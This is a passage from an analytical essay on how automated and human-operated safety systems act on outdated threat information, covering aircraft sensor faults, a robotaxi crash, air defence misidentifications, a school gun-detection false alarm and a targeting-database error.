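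Redundancy did not prevent a second dive. Each flight control computer had two channels that checked each other. After the first dive, computer 1's channels disagreed, so the system transferred control of the elevators to computer 2, which used the same rule for ending a hold. Two minutes and 41 seconds after the first dive, another series of spikes, at least four in the reconstruction, caused the second dive. This time the sidesticks had no effect on pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

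A different timer kept the fault from being worse. Below 500 feet, the computers' stall protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds. The computers would already have rejected the unit if a false value had lasted that long, so these spikes could not trigger the protection near the ground. The delay would have been a poor choice if real stalls at that height had to be stopped within a second, but it shows that a well-placed timer can filter out a false threat.

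The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all failed to find it when Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992. Airbus corrected the flaw with new software that had no 1.2-second hold (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011). The software compared the three values in additional ways and checked each one for inconsistency or oscillation over time. If a unit failed this check, the software rejected it for the rest of the flight. Airbus therefore removed a timed hold and extended a latch that did not end in flight. Such a latch suits a faulty sensor, because the aircraft has two others and loses little by ignoring one that has recovered.

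### The Lufthansa A321: a value that never changed

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 kept using an old sensor value because nothing marked it as old. The aircraft was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Interim Report* (2015), two of the aircraft's three angle of attack sensors, which had worked normally until then, froze in position about eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35 °C. They then supplied a constant angle of about 4.5 degrees, which the computers received as a new reading each time.

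An angle of 4.5 degrees was not dangerous when the sensors froze, but the angle that triggers the A321's stall protection falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the trigger angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees. The protection activated at once and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled back on his sidestick, but the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute before the commander took over and pulled his own sidestick fully back. The aircraft levelled out about 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

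The computers wrongly detected a danger of stalling because a reading that was once correct had gone stale, as with the car that plans along an outdated map. That danger had never existed, so this is not a case of a threat that ended. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the same cause, a blockage of two probes during the climb.

The comparison between sensors made the problem worse. The computers checked each value against the average of all three, and the two frozen sensors gave similar values. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that was working. Majority voting relies on faults being independent, but two sensors in the same cold, wet air can fail together. A check for values that never change might have caught the fault, since the recorded angles had stayed constant for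 more than six minutes before the dive. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation was collecting data on how often sensors had behaved this way on other flights.

The dive may also have helped keep the protection active. The aircraft was flying at Mach 0.675 when the autopilot went off and at Mach 0.79 once it was level again. The higher speed lowered the trigger angle further, while the measured angle stayed the same. The Bureau doesn't describe a loop, but its figures imply that the protection widened the gap between the two angles that had triggered it. Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and the protection releases the controls. Because the sensors were frozen, no movement of the aircraft could reduce the measured angle.

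The protection stayed on for about 55 minutes. The commander had to keep pulling on his sidestick to hold the aircraft level while the crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. The crew reset two computers without success. At the technicians' suggestion, they switched off the unit connected to the healthy third sensor, then switched it on again when nothing changed. The technicians then worked out from the transmitted values that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the flight control system changed to a mode without this protection, and the commander no longer had to pull constantly on the sidestick.

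The pilots could end the response only by disabling part of the system, and they had no procedure for doing so. Airbus issued one a month later and warned in its bulletin that even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop such a dive. Airbus's *Avoiding Improper Application of OEB48/49* counts only two improper activations of the protection in 31 years, the first in November 2012. That count must leave out Qantas Flight 72, which happened before then and in which the same type of protection accounted for 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement in the first dive. Improper activations are very rare by either count, but they occurred in some of the most thoroughly tested control systems in civilian use.

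### The Cruise crash: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

In an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, a driverless taxi made a transition in the other direction, leaving a safe state too soon. A car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) published in a filing with California's utilities regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

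| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 seconds | The taxi's software drops her track; it detects her only intermittently from then on |
| −0.3 seconds | The software classes her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 seconds | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi comes to a stop |
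| 1.83 seconds | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip puts the taxi into a degraded mode, and it slows down |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stops for good |

According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software responded to a collision by either pulling the car over out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. The classification was wrong from the start, so it was not a stale state. The state machine was at fault because this classification alone was enough to end the stop. No guard required the software to locate the pedestrian before the car moved.

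The manoeuvre may have had no purpose. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had misjudged its location and was already in the lane next to the kerb. A guard that checked for a missing person would not have needed correct map data, unlike one that checked whether the goal had already been met. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the crash and had lost her within a few metres of the car. Koopman argues that this history alone should have kept the car still until a remote operator approved any movement. Operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

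In state-machine terms, he is asking for a latch. If a person was last seen close to the car and their position is now unknown, the car would stay stopped until someone had accounted for them. In normal traffic, it may be reasonable to delete a person's track after several missed detections, because most people who disappear from view have walked away. After a collision, the same missed detections may mean the person is under the car, where the laser scanners cannot detect them. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

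The taxi finally stopped because of evidence that its own movement had produced. The pedestrian's body resisted the motion, a wheel spun, and the software registered a fault in the taxi's ability to move. Without that fault, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software treated the resistance as a mechanical problem and did not link it to the collision a few seconds earlier, so the taxi slowed gradually over three seconds instead of stopping at once.

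A latch of this kind would have had a drawback for Cruise, whose cars had already drawn heavy criticism for stopping in the street and blocking traffic. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the decision to let the cars pull over on their own. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible, because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust. Even so, Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

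Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software. According to an NHTSA investigation document, the company stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same crash. Cruise's assessment does not cover how the software decides that a stationary car may move again.

Waymo, which also operates driverless taxis, left that decision to a person after one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. The investigation is still open. This case was easier than the one in San Francisco because the student had got up and walked to the kerb before the car needed to move.

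## Air defence: what four incidents show

Air defence crews may have a minute or less to decide whether an approaching object is dangerous, and several of the best-known accidents with automated weapons happened under that pressure. Four of them bear on outdated threat estimates. In one, which killed an officer aboard USS Iwo Jima in 1989, a gun may have fired at a target it had already hit. The other three were false alarms rather than threats that had ended, because the aircraft was never a threat. They are relevant because each crew reportedly relied on something that had once been right, such as a range setting or the alignment of a radar.

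### El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989

On 11 October 1989, the US Navy cargo ship El Paso held a gunnery exercise with the amphibious assault ship Iwo Jima about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. At about 4:30 p.m., fire from El Paso's Phalanx gun hit Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

In the more specific version that now circulates, the Phalanx hit a target drone, selected it again as a threat while it was falling, and fired a second time with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. This would be the only one of the four incidents in which the threat was real, at least for the purposes of the exercise, and had ended.

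That version is thinly sourced. The Navy's first public statements, which newspapers carried two days later, described shrapnel, projectiles or "unidentified objects" from the Phalanx, but mentioned neither a drone nor a second burst. They are also consistent with the gun firing correctly at an intact drone with Iwo Jima somewhere behind it. In that case the threat estimate was right, and the fault lay in the ships' positions or the directions in which the gun was free to fire. Without the Navy's own investigation, the second burst is unconfirmed.

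The claim is plausible because a drone that has just been hit still returns an echo, still moves fast and may still be coming closer, so the gun's kill assessment could continue to classify it as a threat. The drone also loses height, but a gun that stopped firing whenever its target began to descend would let through a missile diving at the ship.

The gun also aims lower as its target falls. If a drone is 1,000 metres away and 200 metres up, the gun aims about 11 degrees above the horizon. By the time the drone has dropped to 20 metres, the gun aims at about 1 degree, and rounds that miss could hit a ship beyond it. Firing is therefore most dangerous to other ships at the end of the engagement, when it does the least good.

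If the second burst happened, the machine's assessment was wrong, but people had chosen the gun's mode and the ships' positions. They may also have had a way to stop it. On USS Vincennes, a year earlier, one Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). An operator on El Paso probably could not have used such a switch in time, because a burst lasts seconds and the operator would first have had to notice that the drone was falling. Blocking the gun from firing towards Iwo Jima would have protected that ship without anyone having to judge the drone's state.

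### Vincennes, 1988: a signal from the wrong place

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. It took off 27 minutes late from an airport that the Iranian military also used. Four minutes earlier, Vincennes had opened fire on a group of Iranian gunboats.

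Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many targets at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's track and many of the operators' button presses.

| Time (GMT) | The airliner, from the ship's recordings | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet | An operator enters it as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
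| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military identification signal and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an Iranian F-14 and plans to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain decides to wait |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles, above 11,000 feet | An operator soon begins to report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
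| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The identification signal came from a transponder, an aircraft radio that replies to coded signals from the ground or a ship. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III replies, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were replying in Mode II with the code 1100, and the operator reported that code. But the Airbus was not sending Mode II replies, and its manufacturer had never delivered an airliner equipped to send them.

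Vincennes could read transponders in two ways. Aegis queried the transponders of the aircraft it was tracking about once a minute and attached each reply to a track. For Flight 655 it recorded only Mode III, code 6760, which was correct. The operator who reported Mode II was using a separate indicator that showed replies from a chosen range of distances, called the range gate. He had set the gate on the Bandar Abbas area. The gate didn't follow the aircraft he had selected, so he had to move it by hand as the airliner flew on.

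Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface of the sea, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship, and the operator could have mistaken its reply for the airliner's. The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings called this possible or plausible, because they could not verify the source of the signal. *The Fog of War*, a later account by the Naval History and Heritage Command, presents it as fact.

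Whether the range gate was stale depends on when the signal arrived. The operator remembered seeing it three to four minutes before the missile launch. By 06:50, the airliner was about 13 nautical miles from the runway, so a gate still set on Bandar Abbas was showing replies from a place the airliner had left. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote only that the signal came in the first minutes of the flight. If it came in the first few seconds, the airliner and the parked aircraft were both inside the gate, and an up-to-date setting would have caused the same confusion.

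### A label that nobody withdrew

The Mode II signal appeared once, or possibly twice, and led an operator to tag the track "F-14" on the ship's large display. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about air contacts, questioned the aircraft again after the Mode II report and got only Mode III, but the tag stayed until the end. Nothing on the display showed the crew how few readings the tag was based on.

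The crew also missed other chances to correct the label. At 06:51, one officer jumped up and told the captain and his air defence adviser that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew had a schedule in the room that listed the flight, departing at 06:20. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a sailor who checked found no matching flight, partly because of the dark room, a change of time zone and the airliner's delay. The schedule was itself an outdated estimate by then, although the delay alone should not have hidden the flight from someone searching for recent departures.

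Aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, the captain judged that the contact was not a threat, and two sailors later recalled identifying it as a civil flight. The comparison is not quite fair, because the airliner was heading almost straight for Vincennes but was going to pass Sides. Still, the two ships were exchanging radar data, so their different conclusions show that the data did not force anyone to apply the label.

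The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the false identification made little difference. Standing orders told ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the contact would have kept that designation without the F-14 report, and he thought the crew would probably have acted the same way. He added that an attacker could disguise itself by replying in Mode III or send nothing, as Iranian fighters had done in April. That is a fair point, because if real F-14s often kept Mode II switched off, each reply without it was only weak evidence against an F-14. But the rule in the standing orders classed the aircraft as an assumed enemy before anyone had observed anything hostile about it, and Crist said he would have the rule corrected.

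### Reports of a descent during a climb

Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. U.S. Department of Defense investigators confirmed this from the ship's radar, the altitude sent by the airliner's transponder and the testimony of the crew of USS Sides. Yet in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain also heard that it was speeding up.

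The coordinator's console was receiving current altitudes, which were rising, so old data does not explain this case. Medical experts whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening may misperceive whatever contradicts it. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was attacking. If that explanation is right, the outdated label did worse than persist after new evidence arrived, because it caused the coordinator to misread that evidence.

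The report's timeline also suggests a mix-up over track numbers, though it does not show that this misled anyone. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. Sides had numbered it 4131, and when the computers matched the two tracks, they kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British ship on the data link assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone still using 4474 for the airliner would then have seen accurate data about the wrong aircraft. An operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds after the reassignment and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was actually about 380.

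Those two men also remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The ship's system showed the airliner at that height only after the missiles had hit it and it was falling, so part of what they recalled may have come from after the hit. That cannot explain the spoken reports of a descent, which began earlier. The investigators never fully reconciled those reports with the tapes.

The two reviewers disagreed about how much the reports mattered. Crist thought that the last one, of a rapid descent towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". The Chairman thought this report alone was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning and could have attacked from its true height. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunboat battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The captain testified that altitude was one of many pieces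 of information, but his testimony cannot establish what he would have done without it.

### People and machines aboard Vincennes

Early press coverage blamed the crew. Time, citing leaks, reported that the investigation faulted the operators and not Aegis, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* described the crew as having misinterpreted what the computers showed. The tapes support this, though they are limited evidence. Aegis had the correct transponder code and altitude throughout, and the crew made the decision to fire. A missile operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request permission to switch on the guidance radar, but the requests failed because the officer responsible had not completed the authorisation. That officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button when prompted to select a weapon.

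Still, design contributed to several of the human errors. The range gate did not follow its target when the target moved. The computer had the correct information, but the large displays that the captain used could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to compare successive numbers on a small readout during a gun battle. His adviser had such a readout directly in front of him and, in Crist's view, needed only a glance to find the mistake. The adviser said that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. The Chairman insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended studying a display that would mark a contact as "ascending" or "descending".

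### Flight PS752, 2020: a radar that was not realigned

An error in a stored setting played a larger part in Iran's account of Flight PS752. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for a counterattack. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board.

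The unit was operating a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles. The radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, and the system adds the vehicle's heading. The crew has to reset that heading after each move. According to Iran, this crew had moved the vehicle and had not realigned the system with north. Iran gave the error as 107 degrees in its July 2020 report and 105 degrees in its final report.

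With either figure, an aircraft 10 kilometres from the unit would have appeared about 16 kilometres from its true position, so an airliner leaving the airport could have looked like something arriving from another direction. The alignment was presumably right at the previous site. On this account, it was a stale setting that the radar applied to every new reading. This unit's radar showed a harmless aircraft in the wrong place, whereas the Patriot at Dhahran had searched the wrong area for a real missile.

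Iran said that after the misalignment, the operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target, his message to the command centre did not get through, and he fired without the required permission. Getting any one of these steps right could have stopped the attack. The crew could also have discovered the misalignment earlier by comparing the radar picture with ordinary traffic, since every departure from a nearby airport would have appeared off by the same angle.

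The Canadian government appointed a forensic team to examine the case because many of the victims were citizens or residents of Canada. In 2021 the team reported no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, and accepted that the operator had probably mistaken it for a threat. But it objected that Iran had produced little evidence for its account and had concentrated on the last people in the chain. It said Iran had not properly explained why its commanders kept the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack, or why they had so little control over a missile unit close to a busy airport.

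The geometry supports the view that misalignment cannot be the whole explanation. Rotating a radar picture changes a target's apparent direction and course but not its distance, height or speed, and a climbing aircraft still appears to climb. The operator, like the crew of Vincennes, had some correct evidence on his screen. Iran is the only source for how much time he had to weigh it, and for the angle of the misalignment and its cause. Outsiders could not inspect the vehicle's settings as Fogarty's team had inspected the tapes from Vincennes.

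In Iran's account, the system operated as configured and two people made mistakes. One failed to align the radar and the other decided to fire. Whether that division of blame is fair depends on what the designers could reasonably have expected of a crew. If a vehicle can be driven to a new position and switched on with its old heading, someone has to remember to realign the radar, possibly in the dark and in a hurry.

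### Gettysburg, 2024: jets that had supposedly landed

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 (shortly before midnight on the 21st in GMT, which the Navy used). It was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman during operations against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Gettysburg had been in the area for four days. An official told The War Zone that the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

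Air Force Times gives the fullest account of the Navy's investigation. The carrier launched strikes at about 17:00. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the ships and aircraft were without Link 16, the radio network they use to share their positions. The Houthis responded faster than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against missiles and drones. The change surprised the captain of Gettysburg, who called his superiors to object. As the jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

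Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, and the cruiser's system showed them as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Between 23:25 and 23:26, Gettysburg fired a missile at each. The two men in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet accelerated and manoeuvred, and the missile passed one or two aircraft-lengths behind it and exploded in the water. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile deactivated before impact, which may be the same event as seen from the ship. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

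The belief that every jet had landed was not strictly stale, because it was false from the start. The investigators found that the crew also wrongly expected Link 16 and the identification equipment to be working, although both had been failing for weeks. That expectation fits the term better, because the equipment had presumably worked at some point. According to The Washington Times, the watch on Gettysburg changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the fault in the identification system. The handover was an obvious time to tell them. An operator who thinks the system is working will find an aircraft that does not identify itself suspicious, even though its silence means very little when the system is broken.

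The crew may also have been responding to a Houthi attack that had already ended. In that case their general alarm was stale, even though the jets themselves had never been dangerous. An unattributed account on the Brazilian site Ubirata Online mentions some confusion over whether the attack was over, but the fuller press accounts do not develop the point, and it needs a better source.

### Five minutes without an order to stop

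The carrier group had evidence of the mistake in the same minute as the shooting. At 23:25, the group's military lawyer noticed the marks of friendly aircraft on what others had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Then someone on the radio told the ship to stop shooting. According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the battle watch captain (the officer in charge of the watch) gave no order to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

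The duty to cancel an attack on the wrong target is of little use to a pilot if the missile arrives before the order takes effect. Even an immediate order might not have saved the first jet, because the missile may already have been close to it. The second launch came within about a minute of that report, so an order given within seconds could have prevented it only if the crew had received and obeyed it at once. The delay left the third jet at risk for minutes, during which the ship could have fired again and had no formal order not to. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

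The official explanations focus on people and preparation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not press their doubts with those in charge. Gettysburg and the carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that their group practice had lasted only two days. Task & Purpose reports that investigators also considered physiological and psychological factors that may have impaired the watch team. Officials told reporters that the accident was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

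Faulty equipment may also help explain the shooting. With a working identification system and a reliable data link, the two jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and the group's cohesion would not have been tested that night. But none of these accounts describes an automatic launch, and the investigation treats the decision to shoot as the captain's. The Washington Times notes that "multiple data points" showed that the aircraft were friendly, so the crew could have identified them correctly even with the equipment they had. The fleet commander accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from worn equipment and an unpractised group.

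### Whether a second look would have helped

In the three cases where an aircraft was misidentified, at most a setting or a belief was out of date. Checking again would have helped only if the check did not rely on that setting or belief.

On Vincennes, a second look at the consoles would have been enough to correct the mistake, because the computers had the true altitude and transponder code, and neither depended on the range gate. The Tor-M1 crew needed an outside reference, such as a known landmark, the airport's departures or a reply from a command centre, because another sweep of their misaligned radar would have shown the airliner in the wrong place again with the same apparent precision. On Gettysburg, questioning the jets again through faulty equipment could have returned the same silence, but calling the carrier to ask who was still flying might have identified them.

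Removing people from the decision would not have fixed the underlying problem in any of the three cases. An automatic system that fired on Aegis's own data might have spared Flight 655, since those data showed an airliner in a normal climb, but it would still have started from the order to assume that aircraft from Iran were enemies. An automatic Tor-M1 would have used the same wrong heading as its operator. On Gettysburg, software that treated the missing identification as evidence of an enemy would have made the crew's mistake faster, with less chance that anyone would hold back from firing at the third jet.

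## When a correction does not reach those who act

In the Gettysburg shooting, almost five minutes passed after the first report of the mistake without an order to stop. A correction can take much longer, or never arrive, when people and programs have copied a threat report into several places. A *retraction* is a message or record that an earlier threat report no longer holds. It prevents a response only if it reaches every copy of the report that can trigger one.

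### One record, many copies

Suppose a woman reports her car stolen. The police enter it in a central database, and each patrol car downloads the list of stolen cars at 6 a.m. At noon, officers find the car and return it to her, and a clerk removes the entry. At 3 p.m., a patrol car's camera matches her number plate to that morning's list, and the officers stop her with guns drawn.

| | Path |
|---|---|
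| Report | Owner → central database → list in the patrol car → armed stop |
| Retraction | Clerk → central database → no further until 6 a.m. |

The officers act on the list in their car, and that list still contains the error, although the central database has been correct since noon. An inspector who examined only the database would find nothing wrong.

The police could close this gap in two ways. They could send each withdrawal to every patrol car at once, which requires a list of everyone who has a copy and confirmation that each car received it. Or officers could look up the original entry before each stop, which requires a working radio link and takes a few seconds. Neither method works well for informal copies. If an officer has written "blue Ford, stolen, driver may be armed" on a notepad, no message will update the note, and it has no entry number to look up.

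Deleting the entry can also fail. A neighbouring police force that copied it on Monday might send its own list back on Tuesday, and the central software would accept the theft as new because it has no such entry. The withdrawal therefore has to stay on record for as long as old copies are in use.

Adding recipients makes an alert more likely to work, because only one of them has to act on it, but makes a retraction more likely to fail, because everyone who can start a response has to notice it. If 15 people can each start a response, and each has a 95 percent chance of noticing the retraction, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 notice it is 46 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, it is 86 percent.

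A mistaken retraction removes protection from everyone it reaches. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their helmets. About 20 minutes later an Iranian drone hit their command post and killed six of them, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Radar never detected the drone, so it may have been a new threat, and the one that sent the soldiers into the bunkers may have ended by the time of the announcement.

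### Kenwood High School: a cancellation that nobody saw in time

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, a retraction reached the phone of the person who acted, but the person did not notice it. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. When it raises an alert, safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives the timeline for 20 October 2025.

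| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

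The police found Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he says about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its findings. The principal had received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and stopped to enlarge the image. The inspector general wrote that someone who enlarged the image on a phone might miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. The principal looked at the evidence again, but the image could not show that others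 had already reviewed it and found no gun.

There was never a gun, so the detection was a false alarm, like braking for the steel plate in the road. Omnilert's maker attributed it to the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image, while the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The stale information was the alert's status. "Awaiting review" was accurate at 7:04, but safety staff had cancelled the alert by 7:06, and the principal was still treating it as open eleven minutes later.

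The police department should have been able to catch the mistake, because its own facilitator had helped cancel the alert. The inspector general also found that 10 of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the department. But by the time the alert reached patrol officers, it had gone from an Omnilert message to a phone call to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who received that report would have had little reason to search for a cancelled Omnilert alert.

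The school system had treated the principal's copy of the alert as information only, but the principal could still call the police. There is a case for leaving principals that option, because if the safety staff cancelled an alert about a real gun, a principal who recognised the gun could get help. But this safeguard works only if the principal knows about the cancellation and disagrees with it.

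Cancellation was also the normal outcome. Omnilert had sent the school system thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. A cancellation that changed the video page, for example by putting a banner across the image, would have been harder to miss than a second text message. In tests of AI agents, Liu and colleagues similarly found that replacing the outdated text worked better than adding a correction.

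The inspector general recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the school system review how many people receive them. Both recommendations address the way the retraction failed. The inspector general also recommended training twice a year, and could not verify earlier training because the school system supplied no attendance logs. In the joint statement printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, the school system and the police promised reminders about procedure and told administrators to contact the safety director directly with any concerns. That may not be enough, since the principal tried to contact safety staff on the evening of the alert, apparently without success.

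### Minab: a school in the targeting records

The principal at Kenwood missed a correction that was a few minutes old. In the Iranian city of Minab, a correction had existed for about seven years, but in a system not connected to the database the US military used to choose targets.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45 local time, according to Just Security. Hürriyet Daily News reported that a preliminary US military investigation found outdated intelligence had probably led American forces to hit the school. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

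Sources differ on how many people the strike killed. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Reports also disagree on what the number 168 counts. In March, Livingstone (2026) gave it as a minimum for all deaths in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, while later reports give it as the number of children.

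The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. The investigation and the satellite images that Straight Arrow News describes show how far the record had come to differ from the site.

| Date | The site | The main targeting record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the naval base share one compound | Military facility |
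| 2016–2017 | A barrier and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Unchanged |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Unchanged |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a separate system | Unchanged |
| February 2026 | A working school | Unchanged |

The Minab record is a stale state in the full sense because the site had once been what the record listed. The airliners shot down by Vincennes and the Tor-M1 crew, by contrast, had never been military aircraft. It is less clear whether the school building itself had ever been military. NDTV writes that the school was built almost a decade ago on land that a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had occupied. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a building that the US had classified as a naval facility and that later became a school.

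Deleting the record would have been the wrong correction in either case, because the base next door was still there. Someone had to split the entry in two and reclassify one part. That takes more work than withdrawing a false alarm, and it could not happen automatically when someone noted that the site had changed.

### Why the record did not change

The main targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

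The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the main database. A review that consults only the old entry cannot show that the site has changed.

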